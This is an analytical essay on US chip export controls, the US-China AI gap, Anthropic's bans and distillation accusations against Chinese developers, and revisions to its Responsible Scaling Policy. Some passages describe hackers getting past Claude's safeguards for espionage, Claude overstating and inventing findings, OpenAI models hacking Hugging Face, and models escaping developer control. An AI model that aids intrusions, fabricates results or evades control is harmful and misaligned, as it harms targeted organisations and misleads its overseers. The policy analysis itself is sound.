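The first three are the furthest along. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed on 3 December to include them in the annual defence bill. Scott's approval was the last the negotiators needed. Both chambers still had to pass the final text, which was due within days. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, but the White House often lobbies for changes at this stage.

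The bills have changed over time. Kasanmascheff (2026) reports in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* that the AI OVERWATCH Act, as introduced, gave Congress 30 days to block certain export licences, and that a House committee approved it by 42 votes to 2 in January. Lau and colleagues describe a revised version from November that would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips, while Eastland's more recent account gives a minimum of 18 months. The MATCH Act has become milder. An earlier version prohibited toolmakers from servicing restricted machines in China, but they would now be able to do so with US permission, so Chhabra would get only part of what he asked for. The act would require US officials to negotiate with allies first, and would then direct the administration to impose the controls on foreign companies.

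If Eastland's description of the AI OVERWATCH Act is right, the Act would not in itself stop the H200 sales that Amodei compared to arming North Korea, because the H200 is less advanced than the chips the Act covers. Trump has repeatedly said that he opposes selling Blackwells to China, so the ban would mostly turn his existing position into law.

Before the Commerce Department acted on overseas data centres, a Chinese developer could rent access abroad to chips it was not allowed to buy. Under an interim rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, exporters need a licence for certain shipments to data centres abroad that supply significant computing power to companies headquartered in China and some other countries. A data centre operator can also need a licence before it starts serving such a customer with covered chips it already has.

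Anthropic had been asking for much of this since 2025. Nvidia opposed tighter controls, and in late 2025, with White House support, it persuaded Congress to drop another chip measure from the defence bill. Megaspeed, a data centre company in Singapore that had bought large numbers of Nvidia chips, faced allegations of passing restricted ones to China.

### How much smuggling there is

The scandal also produced the clearest admission so far about smuggling. According to Engadget's *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony*, senators questioned Huang on 3 December 2026 about his November 2025 statement to Bloomberg that Nvidia had found no diversion of its chips to China. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) quotes his new answer: "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it."

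Huang denied that Nvidia had knowingly diverted anything. In The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026), he blamed a long supply chain in which the smuggler is a customer of a customer's customer. He said Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed had smuggled chips, although Nvidia's general counsel had put Megaspeed on a no-sale list. Nvidia and the Justice Department are still investigating.

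On the main point, Anthropic was right in 2025 and Nvidia's reply was misleading. Nvidia had a point about the baby bump example, because AI servers are heavy and anyone who wants thousands of them will use shell companies and data centres in third countries. But Anthropic had described that route too, in the same document as its more colourful examples.

Neither Huang's admission nor the anecdotes show how large the smuggling trade was. Anthropic wrote in April 2025 of documented cases worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Its own figures imply a price of about $23,500 per H100, so $500 million would buy roughly 21,000 chips. Investigators will have missed some shipments, perhaps most. Amodei told ChinaTalk that the controls were never really designed to keep a Chinese company from getting a few tens of thousands of chips, which is about the size of the documented trade. If Nvidia and AMD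 delivered the 880,000 chips that the Commerce Department approved, those would matter far more than the known smuggling.

### How far behind China is

Chhabra testified that the best US-designed chips were about four times as capable as the best Chinese-made ones, and that US companies probably had a hundred times as many chips made. Together, these figures imply that US companies' chips provide about 400 times as much new computing power. The figures rest on testimony by Trump administration officials, who had an interest in showing that the controls worked. They also compare only what each side makes, and Chinese developers can also use imported, smuggled and rented chips.

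The gap in models is much smaller. CAISI's 2026 estimate put DeepSeek's V4 Pro about eight months behind the best US models. The estimate compares release dates, and a company may have a finished model for months before releasing it. It also depends on which tasks CAISI chose, since a model can be close to the frontier in mathematics and well behind in another area.

In a simulated network attack that UK AISI and CAISI ran in July 2026, Kimi K3 completed about three-fifths as many steps as the strongest US models. This gap is hard to convert into months, because the later steps of an attack may be much harder than the earlier ones. The test covered only one kind of skill, but it suggests that a developer can do well on general benchmarks and still be some way behind on long, difficult tasks.

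The US advantage in making chips is several hundredfold, but its lead in models is only about eight months. Amodei guesses that the cost of a given capability falls about fourfold a year. At that rate, being eight months behind is roughly equivalent to having two and a half times less to spend on training. Part of the difference between this figure and the advantage in making chips must come from China's use of chips it did not make itself. US companies also divide their chips among many competing models and hundreds of millions of users. Chinese developers may have better methods than their budgets suggest, and some may have trained on the outputs of US models. The calculation is crude, but it is a reason to be cautious about inferring a lead in AI from a lead in chips.

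### Evidence that controls work, and that they do not

Anthropic argued in its April 2025 summary that Chinese developers had themselves confirmed the effect of the controls. It said that DeepSeek and others openly called chip restrictions their main constraint, and that they needed two to four times as much computing power as US companies to get similar results. But developers everywhere complain about a shortage of chips, and a company gains some credit by describing how much it achieved despite the shortage.

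Chhabra cited Xi Jinping, who spoke of shortcomings in "key core technologies" at a Politburo meeting on AI in April 2025 and told officials to face up to the gap. Xi's remarks are good evidence that China's leadership feels its dependence on foreign technology, but they also support the critics, since he was telling officials to end that dependence. Chhabra answers that Beijing would pursue self-sufficiency in any case, and would use American chips to fill the gaps until its own companies were strong enough to push foreign ones out. He thinks this happened with 5G telecommunications equipment.

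The history of Nvidia's H800 chip supports the view that restrictions encourage better methods. In 2022 the United States restricted chip exports based on a combination of the chips' computing power and the speed at which they exchange data with each other. Nvidia responded with the H800, which exchanged data more slowly and was therefore legal to sell to China until 2023. Amodei told ChinaTalk that Anthropic noticed early on that developers could train models in ways that got around the slower connections. DeepSeek, which reportedly had many H800s, had a strong incentive to find such ways. Phenomenal World (2025) argues more generally that the US restrictions were at least as likely to have spurred Chinese innovation as to have contained it. It gives this as one of two reasons why Washington no longer agreed that national security came before selling key technology to rivals. The other is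 that American technology companies had reached the limits of what they could earn under hardware controls and were looking abroad.

Efficient training methods only partly substitute for chips, because a developer with more chips can use the same methods. When DeepSeek publishes a better way to train, US companies can adopt it and regain their lead. A Chinese model that is merely capable enough to do harm is more troubling for supporters of controls. Kimi K3 could help someone attack a company without matching the best US model, and its weights are open to anyone. For that kind of risk, controls can at most delay when a given capability becomes public.

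### The missing comparison

Chhabra told the senators that the important question was not whether the controls had been perfect but "where would we be in the AI competition with the CCP without them?" He did not try to answer it. It is the right question, but nobody can observe how the competition would have gone if China had had free access to US chips from 2022 on.

Supporters and critics of the controls can each explain almost any result. If Chinese models are eight months behind American ones, a supporter can say they would have been level without the controls, and a critic can say they would have been eight months behind anyway. A critic can also say that without the controls Chinese companies would have bought Nvidia's chips, worried less about efficiency and fallen further behind. DeepSeek's success in January 2025 convinced many commentators that the controls had failed, but three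 months later Anthropic discussed the company under the heading "DeepSeek Shows Controls Work". Someone who would call for tighter controls after a strong Chinese model and credit the controls after a weak one learns little from either model about whether the controls work.

Changes in the gap over time offer a little evidence of whether the controls work. Controls work slowly, because developers keep using the chips they already have, so the gap should widen as those chips age. Anthropic's prediction for 2027 implies this. By the same rough conversion as before, a tenfold cost disadvantage would put a developer that spent as much as its US rivals about 20 months behind. In early 2025 Amodei put DeepSeek 7 to 10 months behind, and in 2026 CAISI estimated about eight. The estimates used different methods, but so far they don't show the gap growing. It has not obviously shrunk either, although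 Huang's side had warned that China was rapidly catching up.

Selling H200s to China would have tested the controls more directly. If several hundred thousand had reached Chinese developers and their models had then narrowed the gap with American ones, the case for controls would be much stronger. Without that evidence, I put more trust in the basic mechanism, that a developer with fewer chips can train and run less, than in any estimate of how many months the controls have added to the American lead.

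### Whether lost sales help Huawei

Much of the disagreement between Anthropic and Nvidia depends on what limits Huawei's chip production. If Huawei could make many more chips but lacks the customers, each sale Nvidia loses goes to Huawei, and a ban speeds up the competitor it is meant to hold back. But if Huawei already sells every chip it can make and lacks the equipment to make more, keeping Nvidia out leaves China with fewer chips in total.

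The second picture seems more accurate for the next few years. China cannot legally obtain ASML's most advanced lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on chips, and Chhabra says it is struggling to make advanced chips in quantity without them. Over a longer period, Nvidia's argument gets stronger, because a guaranteed home market gives Huawei revenue, experience and software written for its chips. When ChinaTalk put this to Amodei, he agreed that China would probably catch up within 10 to 15 years. He called that "almost irrelevant" because he expected the critical period to fall in 2026 or 2027, or by 2030 at the latest.

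The case for chip controls again depends on powerful AI arriving soon. If it is decades away, the controls may help Huawei replace American chipmakers. Controls on chipmaking equipment are easier to defend on either timeline because they slow Huawei's own chip development.

### What Anthropic says the controls are for

Anthropic has almost always justified its requests to the government as ways to protect or widen America's lead. In March 2025 it wrote about widening the lead, and in April about securing America's compute advantage. Chhabra wanted the United States and its allies to keep "as large of a lead as possible", and said the main policy question was how to keep China behind for as long as possible. His testimony does not mention the RSP or suggest that American companies might use the lead to take more care. He did propose common standards under which developers would test models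 before release and publish the results, but he presented these mainly as a response to the risks of Chinese models, and expected them to make allied countries prefer American ones. In its response to the Action Plan, Anthropic also asked for transparency from US developers, again in the name of "securing American AI leadership".

Amodei himself has argued for export controls both to keep democracies at the front of AI development and to gain time for safety. His essay on DeepSeek opened with the first reason, and within weeks he told ChinaTalk that a two-year lead might leave six months for safety. A year later, according to the financial site Finviz, he told Axios that cutting off China's supply of chips would give "the time and the buffer to deal with these dangers properly".

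A charitable explanation for the difference is that a lead has to exist before anyone can use it, and a company that wants votes from senators who care about China will talk about China. But the two purposes call for different decisions later. Amodei's version allows some of the lead to be used for slowing down once it is large enough. If the lead should be as large as possible, as in Chhabra's version, it is never large enough to give any up. A senator who backed controls after hearing Chhabra would not have agreed to anything about slowing down.

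Anthropic has since asked more forcefully for restraint at home. Amodei's 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* lists chip controls and transparency laws among the measures that safety advocates had pursued to "preserve optionality" while stronger ones seemed out of reach. He now wanted qualified third parties to test the most powerful models, and the government to be able to block any that posed unacceptable risks. The buffer reading predicts this kind of request, although it came more than a year after the first filing on chips. Congress has also taken up chips first. In early December 2026, the chip bills needed one more vote in each chamber before going to the president, while the FRONTIER Act, a House proposal for federal safety standards, was still under revision.

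## Restrictions on Chinese-owned customers and accusations of distillation

Anthropic needed Congress and the Commerce Department to tighten chip controls, but it could restrict access to Claude on its own. In September 2025 it barred Chinese-owned companies from using Claude, and over the following year it publicly accused Chinese hackers and AI developers of misusing its models. Anthropic lost customers because of the ban, but some of the companies it acted against were competitors, so critics asked whether it was protecting national security or its own sales.

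### The ownership rule

Anthropic already refused to serve customers in China, but Chinese companies could still sign up through subsidiaries in other countries. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) announced a rule to prevent this. It bars any organisation whose ownership puts it under the control of a country where Claude is unavailable, wherever the organisation operates. This includes companies more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in such a country. The Decoder reported that the rule took effect immediately, also applied to Russia, Iran and North Korea, and was the first of its kind from a major US AI company.

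Anthropic argued that Chinese law can force a company to share data or help the intelligence services, whatever its staff would prefer. A subsidiary might therefore use Claude to build something that ends up with the Chinese military. It might also distil Claude, training its own model on Claude's outputs, and "compete globally with trusted technology companies" from the United States and its allies. Anthropic thus gave competition as one of its reasons for the rule, but it did not connect the rule with developing AI more slowly or carefully. In the same post, it called for faster energy construction in the US to support AI scaling.

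An Anthropic executive told the Financial Times that the rule would cost "the low hundreds of millions of dollars" in revenue, according to Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025). Outsiders cannot check this estimate. The rule works best against customers who are honest about their owners, and within months Anthropic reported thousands of fraudulent accounts.

### The espionage campaign

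In mid-September 2025, within two weeks of announcing the rule, Anthropic detected hackers using its programming tool, Claude Code, to break into other organisations' systems. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), published in November, attributed the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The hackers targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. It estimated that Claude had done 80 to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the most important steps. Anthropic banned the accounts, notified affected organisations and contacted the authorities.

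The report contained little that outsiders could verify. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, complained that it had no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that help defenders recognise an attacker. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, replied in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* that the company had shared them privately with technology firms and research labs. That helps those organisations protect themselves but doesn't let anyone else check Anthropic's account.

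Klein said the group's infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state hackers, and that its targets matched the likely goals of China's Ministry of State Security. The hackers also worked office hours, took weekends off and appeared to stop for a Chinese holiday. Office hours are weak evidence, since anyone can imitate them, and Anthropic did not publish the details of the overlaps. A Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman said China does not support hacking. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, told CyberScoop it was odd that state hackers would choose a closely monitored American model over a Chinese one, and suggested that they wanted to be seen. The hackers may also have chosen Claude because they found it better at the work.

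Several researchers doubted that Claude had worked as independently as Anthropic claimed. Klein himself said that people had done the hardest part, building the software that directed the operation, and that a person reviewed Claude's results before it went on to the next stage. According to Anthropic's report, Claude often overstated its findings and occasionally made them up. In Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*, Katerina Mitrokotsa, a cybersecurity professor at the University of St. Gallen, said the operation looked more like advanced automation than true autonomy. Seun Ajao of Manchester Metropolitan University also thought the account was probably overstated, but he was still concerned because AI tools lower the barriers to espionage. The 80 to 90% figure depends on what counts as a piece of work, and Anthropic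 did not publish a tally.

Even on the sceptics' account, the hackers used an American model and got past Anthropic's safeguards. A US lead offers less protection if China's intelligence services can use the leading model. In its report, Anthropic asked why it should keep developing and releasing models that people can misuse this way, and answered that defenders need the same abilities. It improved its detection systems but did not suggest releasing models more slowly. Publishing the report meant admitting an embarrassing failure, which suggests candour, although it also publicised Claude's abilities.

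### The distillation accusations of February 2026

Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) acknowledges this, but accuses three Chinese developers of distilling Claude without permission. To distil another company's model, a developer typically sends it many prompts about a skill it wants to copy, collects the answers and trains its own model on them. The developer can also use the stronger model to write practice tasks or grade the weaker model's attempts.

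Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts:

| Developer | Exchanges alleged | Main abilities targeted |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | reasoning, grading answers, avoiding politically sensitive content |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | reasoning and tool use, coding, computer use, vision |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | coding, tool use |

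DeepSeek, the best known of the three, accounts for less than 1% of the total. If an average exchange contained 1,000 words, MiniMax would have collected about 13 billion words and DeepSeek about 150 million. Even MiniMax's total would be small next to the trillions of words developers use in pretraining, the first and largest stage, which gives a model its general abilities. But it could matter a good deal in post-training, when developers refine how the model carries out particular tasks.

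Anthropic said it had identified the companies with "high confidence" from internet addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, confirmation from other companies that had seen the same activity. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

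These details make the accusation credible, but Anthropic published no logs or other data that would let others check them. Its count may also be inaccurate. One proxy service, which resold access to Claude, ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts and mixed distillers' requests with those of unrelated customers. Anthropic did not explain how it had separated the two kinds of request.

The larger uncertainty is how much the companies' models gained from what they collected. Anthropic claimed that Chinese developers' rapid progress depended "in significant part" on abilities taken from US models. Testing this would require comparing a model trained with Claude's outputs to one trained without them, which only the Chinese companies could easily do.

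Anthropic used the claim to defend chip controls. It argued that people were mistaking copied abilities for signs that China could innovate around the controls, and that large-scale distillation needs advanced chips. But distillation also saves chips, because the developer of the stronger model has already done most of the work. Amodei later said it lets China "partially evade chip bans". So chip controls can limit distillation, but they are less effective while it continues.

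### Whether copied models lose their safeguards

Anthropic's main safety argument was that illicitly distilled models are unlikely to keep the originals' safeguards. If a developer publishes such a model's weights, anyone can use its dangerous abilities, and authoritarian governments can build them into military and surveillance systems.

Distillation could plausibly make a model less safe. A developer that collects millions of Claude's answers about coding is mostly teaching its model to code, and has no particular reason to collect Claude's refusals. The distilled model also lacks Claude's classifiers. But Anthropic did not test whether distillation made the accused companies' models less safe. The weak safeguards that CAISI and others found in Chinese models may just be the result of small budgets for safety training, and users can remove safeguards from any open-weight model.

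Stopping distillation would therefore slow the spread of dangerous abilities more than it would improve Chinese safeguards. Releasing a more powerful model commercially also gives distillers a better model to copy. The RSP's security standards mostly protect against theft of a model's weights, which distillers don't need because they train on its answers. Delaying general sale of the strongest models would reduce both distillation and the risk of misuse, but Anthropic would lose some revenue. In February Anthropic proposed better detection, stricter account checks and technical changes to make Claude's answers less useful for training.

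The accusation also weakens Amodei's argument that authoritarian countries would carry on if democracies paused. If Chinese progress depends significantly on copying American models, a pause in the United States would slow China too, because Chinese developers would have no newer American models to copy. They could still improve their own models in other ways.

### The White House memorandum and Kimi K3

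OpenAI made similar allegations to US lawmakers in February. On 22 April 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced a bill that would authorise sanctions on companies responsible for distillation, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. The next day Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, issued a memorandum accusing foreign entities, mainly in China, of distilling American models on an industrial scale. He also said the copies did not match the originals' full capabilities, according to Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026).

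The dispute grew in July, when Moonshot released Kimi K3. Kratsios claimed the government had information indicating Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to develop it. He also alleged Moonshot had obtained servers with advanced Nvidia chips and used others in Thailand, according to NDTV's *China Accuses US Of "AI Hegemonism" Amid Row Over Copied Models*. Moonshot replied that the improvements came from its own changes to the model's architecture. These explanations could all be partly right, and if Moonshot did have the chips, it is harder to tell how much distillation contributed.

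*AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reported that other AI researchers objected that there was no evidence for the claim about K3. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) quotes OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman as saying that it was too early to tell whether recent Chinese models had been distilled from OpenAI's. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent nevertheless threatened sanctions and trade restrictions against Chinese companies that engaged in large-scale covert distillation.

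China's Commerce Ministry rejected the accusations on 27 July, calling them "AI hegemonism", and again in September after several US agencies issued a joint advisory. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) reports that the ministry called distillation a common and neutral technique that American companies also use, including on Chinese models. The ministry promised "resolute countermeasures" if the United States used the accusations as a pretext to act against Chinese companies, but also offered to discuss AI risks with the United States.

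The ministry is right that distillation is common, but Anthropic's complaint is about fraudulent accounts and broken terms of service. Chinese developers who publish their models' weights generally allow others to build on them, whereas Anthropic does not sell Claude to these companies. The ministry's threat does support the race reading in one respect, because a measure that Anthropic considers defensive gave Beijing another reason to see American policy as an attempt to hold China back.

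### Chip sales and open-weight models

Kimi K3 also prompted debate over whether the US government should restrict Chinese open-weight models. Some officials were reportedly considering banning American companies from using them. Nvidia's Jensen Huang organised a letter against premature restrictions on open-weight models, and companies including Microsoft, Meta, Google and OpenAI signed it. Anthropic did not, and critics accused it of wanting a ban to protect its business.

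In *Our position on open-weights models*, Amodei (2026) answered that "Anthropic has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". He called models without dangerous capabilities a public good. His main fear was military dominance or repression by an authoritarian government. He argued that banning American companies from using Chinese models would not address this, because such a government could keep its best model secret. He again called for chip controls and wanted the United States to prevent large-scale distillation.

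Amodei also wanted mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, whether open or closed. The tests would apply to Anthropic too, so in this case the company asked for restraint at home as well as restrictions on China, as the buffer reading predicts. But they could affect open-weight models more severely. A dangerous model that passes only because its developer can monitor users and block some requests would fail if its weights were open, because the developer could do neither. Amodei's position therefore rules out a general ban but could still keep the most capable open-weight models off the market.

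He also disagreed with the claims in Huang's letter that open weights make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access helps defenders more than attackers. The Indian Express' *Why Anthropic backs open-weight AI models* quotes his example from biology, in which a capable model might quickly help someone turn a virus into a weapon, while preparing a defence would take years.

Cybersecurity offers some evidence for the other side. After OpenAI's models hacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face tried to use a commercial US model in its response, but the model's safeguards blocked the work. It then used GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model from Z.ai. The case shows that safeguards on closed models can hinder defenders, though one case cannot show whether attackers or defenders gain more from open models overall. The two examples are compatible because software companies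 can often fix a flaw in days, much faster than anyone can vaccinate a population.

### Early signs that blocking distillation works

In September 2026 Anthropic reported nearly 200 million exchanges linked to suspected distillation, which it attributed to Chinese developers including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai. This is about twelve times the February total, but the two figures cover different companies, and better detection may explain part of the increase.

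There is now some evidence that distillation matters to these developers. Z.ai planned to release its flagship model GLM-5.5 in November but missed the date. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* cites a person familiar with the matter who partly blamed increasingly effective safeguards against distillation. If so, Z.ai had been relying to some extent on the outputs of American models. This evidence is suggestive at best, because the source was anonymous and companies often miss release dates for other reasons.

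Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) that measures against distillation would have an effect sooner because they interfere with post-training. Limits on renting chips abroad should matter more for the large pretraining runs behind new flagship models. Because both policies could delay the same models, their effects will be hard to distinguish in 2027 release dates.

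Like chip controls, blocking distillation can lengthen the American lead without making US developers hurry, but it does not commit Anthropic to spending the extra time on safety.

### The charge of commercial interest

Shepard and Eastland report in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei rejects open model ban but calls for testing* that David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, is among those who accuse Anthropic of lobbying to hamstring Chinese competitors. Anthropic does have a conflict of interest, because chip controls and measures against distillation would weaken or delay Chinese models. Axios reported in July that Kimi was cheaper than its US rivals and that American companies were increasingly choosing such alternatives. Anthropic has to recover the cost of training its models, but any cloud company can download an open-weight model and sell access to it for little more than the cost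 of running it. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public in 2026, which gave it another reason to worry about cheap substitutes.

Anthropic's motives matter particularly in the dispute over distillation because Anthropic holds most of the evidence. Anyone can examine its arguments about chips, but accepting its count of fraudulent exchanges requires trusting the company.

The dates count against a purely commercial explanation. Amodei was already arguing for chip controls in October 2024, before DeepSeek released R1 and when few American customers were choosing Chinese models over Claude. The dates are a weaker defence on distillation, which Anthropic made a major public issue only in 2026, when Chinese competition had become serious.

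The ownership rule is mixed evidence about Anthropic's motives. A company interested only in revenue would be unlikely to turn away hundreds of millions of dollars. But according to OODA Loop's *Anthropic to stop selling AI services to majority Chinese-owned groups*, the rule could apply to ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba, which build AI models themselves. Refusing to sell to a future competitor can make commercial sense even if it costs money at first. That explains less well why Anthropic also turned away Chinese-owned companies that don't develop AI.

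Amodei's opposition to a ban on open-weight models is better evidence against the commercial explanation, because a ban would have directly helped Anthropic's sales while doing little about the military threat he describes. But he spoke up only after several days of public criticism, when almost every other large AI company had already taken a side. Records of what Anthropic asked officials for before 27 July would be more convincing than his statement. If they showed that its lobbyists had privately supported a ban, the commercial explanation would look much stronger.

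Independent auditors could also examine Anthropic's distillation data under a confidentiality agreement. They could check whether Anthropic had correctly attributed the distillation to Chinese companies, whether American or European developers had broken the same rules, and whether Anthropic had treated those developers the same way. National security could justify greater concern about China, but it would not justify routinely ignoring violations by others.

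Cases in which safety and profit conflict would be the most informative. If a Chinese open-weight model passed strict safety tests and still took many of Anthropic's customers, someone worried mainly about misuse would have little reason to oppose its sale in the United States. Anthropic could also show that it is concerned about more than its competitors by continuing to push for mandatory tests when they delay its own products.

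## What the Responsible Scaling Policy says about less careful competitors

If the race reading is right, the promises to hold back that Anthropic made in the RSP should weaken as the competition gets closer. Anthropic published nine versions of the policy between September 2023 and July 2026. Over that time, it went from rejecting other developers' carelessness as an excuse to treating it as a possible reason to continue. None of the policy's rules about competitors mentions China.

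### From a rogue state to any careless developer

In version 1.0 of the policy, Anthropic (2023) promised to pause scaling or delay new models whenever its ability to build them exceeded its ability to make them safe, and to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. In a footnote, Anthropic wrote that it might relax its safeguards if society's defences improved or if dangerous information became easier to find elsewhere, but that it would not count information available from other companies' language models. If those models posed a catastrophic risk, it added, this "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to".

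Version 1.0 made one exception, for an extreme emergency. Anthropic could imagine substantially loosening its restrictions if a "clearly bad actor (such as a rogue state)" was scaling so recklessly that it would probably cause an imminent global catastrophe, and if AI could help stop that actor. Anthropic would consult governments first and publish its case as far as possible. A Chinese developer that was merely catching up would not have met these conditions. The wording does not clearly point to China either, because American officials have usually used "rogue state" for countries such as North Korea and Iran.

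By version 2.2, which took effect in May 2025, Anthropic had given itself a much broader exception. It applied if another frontier developer had passed or was about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, seriously endangering the world. In that case, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" on its own models, because this would add little to the risk. If it did, it would also acknowledge the overall danger from AI systems, including its own, and invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate them.

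This exception probably dates from version 2.0 of October 2024, since Anthropic calls the two updates that followed minor. The company's change log lists many smaller changes from this period, such as to how often tests are run, but not Anthropic's reversal of its position on other companies' models.

| Version | What Anthropic may do when others are less careful | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (September 2023) | Loosen its restrictions substantially | A clearly bad actor is about to cause a global catastrophe, AI would help stop it, and Anthropic consults governments |
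| 2.2 (May 2025) | Lower the safeguards its models need | Another developer passes the same threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards, and Anthropic presses for US regulation |
| 3.0 (February 2026) | Continue developing and releasing its most capable models | Anthropic has no significant lead, and it explains publicly how competitors affected its decision |
| 3.4 (July 2026) | The same as in 3.0 | The same, but Anthropic adds that it may still choose to pause |

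The 2025 exception depends on what Anthropic later called marginal risk, the danger one company adds to what others have already created. The size of that addition depends on the kind of danger. Suppose a rival's model gives terrorists a 2% chance of building a biological weapon in a given year. A second model without safeguards adds little, because the terrorists need only one. But if the 2% is the chance that a model escapes its developer's control, a second such model raises the chance of at least one escape to almost 4%, because each can escape independently. The argument from marginal risk is therefore much better for misuse than for accidents, but Anthropic's exception covered the thresholds for both.

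Two companies could also use the exception at the same time. If both were about to pass a threshold and neither had its safeguards ready, each could cite the other to justify using it. The promise to lobby for regulation was the only part of the clause that might have resolved this.

### What version 3.0 changed

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) built this exception into its basic design. Anthropic wrote that it had previously promised to keep the risk from its own models acceptable whatever other developers did. It now thought this was a mistake, because the danger to society depends on what all developers do. It therefore separated what it expects to do regardless of others from what it recommends to the whole industry. It said of the recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

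The distance between the plan and the recommendations grows with the danger:

- **Known biological and chemical weapons.** If a model could significantly help people with basic technical training to make such weapons, Anthropic will keep safeguards at least as strong as ASL-3, whatever its competitors do. It expects this to satisfy its recommendation to the industry.
- **New kinds of biological and chemical weapons.** Anthropic will extend ASL-3 protections to more uses and advise policymakers on the likeliest threats. Its recommendation is stricter, and would probably require security good enough to resist well-resourced attackers.
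- **Automated research.** If models could do or dramatically speed up the work of large research teams, Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong argument that even users backed by the most powerful states could not use the models for a catastrophe. Developers should also show that their own chief executives could not get around the safeguards. Anthropic's plan for itself is to monitor its AI development closely, test its models for dangerous goals and carry out ambitious security research. It says it cannot guarantee safety at this level alone.

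Under the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic still promises to delay for the most advanced models, but only in two situations. The first is when Anthropic has or will soon have such a model and there is "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have one. Anthropic will then delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, though it may stop waiting once it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second is when there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk and Anthropic's own safeguards are worse. If a competitor merely introduces a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it but need not delay.

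Version 3.0 of the policy does not promise a delay when a careless competitor is close behind or ahead, which is when a delay would hurt Anthropic most. In 2023, the company ruled out using other developers' dangerous models as an excuse, to avoid a "race to the bottom". In version 3.0, it hopes to avoid the same race by promising to be careful if other developers are also careful.

Anthropic also changed how the policy handles uncertainty. Under version 2.2, doubt about a model's abilities led to stricter safeguards. Under version 3.0, Anthropic promises to delay only if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, or strong evidence that all competitors that have one, or soon will, have contained the risk. Either kind of evidence may be hard to get, because AI companies often keep their best models private for months. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the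 information to tell which situation it is in and will have to use its judgment. It also doesn't specify how many months ahead it must be to have a significant lead.

The promises to delay also apply only at a very high level of capability. In version 3.0, they cover a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the average pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Under version 3.4, a model instead qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI has probably contributed to a doubling of the rate of progress. If a chip shortage would have halved the rate of progress but AI tools made up the whole loss, Anthropic would not count the doubling test as met, because the rate would be unchanged. It reasons that the test should detect runaway improvement, which a steady rate does not show. That is a reasonable aim, but it also means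 that AI could become very important to Anthropic's research before the company had to consider delaying.

### What replaced the old pledge

Anthropic added two kinds of public document that are meant to keep pressure on it without fixed rules about when to stop. A Frontier Safety Roadmap sets out its goals for security, safeguards, policy and alignment (getting models to do what people intend). The goals are "not hard commitments", but Anthropic will report whether it met them and will try not to weaken them merely because it is failing to meet them. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it had met two of the goals by launching its ambitious security research projects and completing an internal report on how changes to its data retention policies could improve its safeguards. Both goals were to begin or finish a piece of work, so outsiders can learn little from them about how much safer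 the models had become.

Risk Reports, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months, are more useful for the question of competition. In each one, the company must describe the dangers of its models, explain how well its safeguards work and give its reasons for thinking that the benefits justify the remaining risk. If it thinks that AI systems like its own pose a high risk across the industry, and it continues partly because others would pose the risk anyway, it must also:

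- compare its models and safeguards with those of its competitors, as far as it knows them;
- explain how the comparison affected its decision;
- state what good it expects from continuing; and
- report what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation.

If this reasoning plays a major part in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its mission, must approve the report. Normally the chief executive and the officer responsible for the RSP decide. This is better than the 2025 exception in one way, because Anthropic has to show its reasoning about competitors rather than just assert that its own contribution is small. But Anthropic can still release the model if it meets these requirements.

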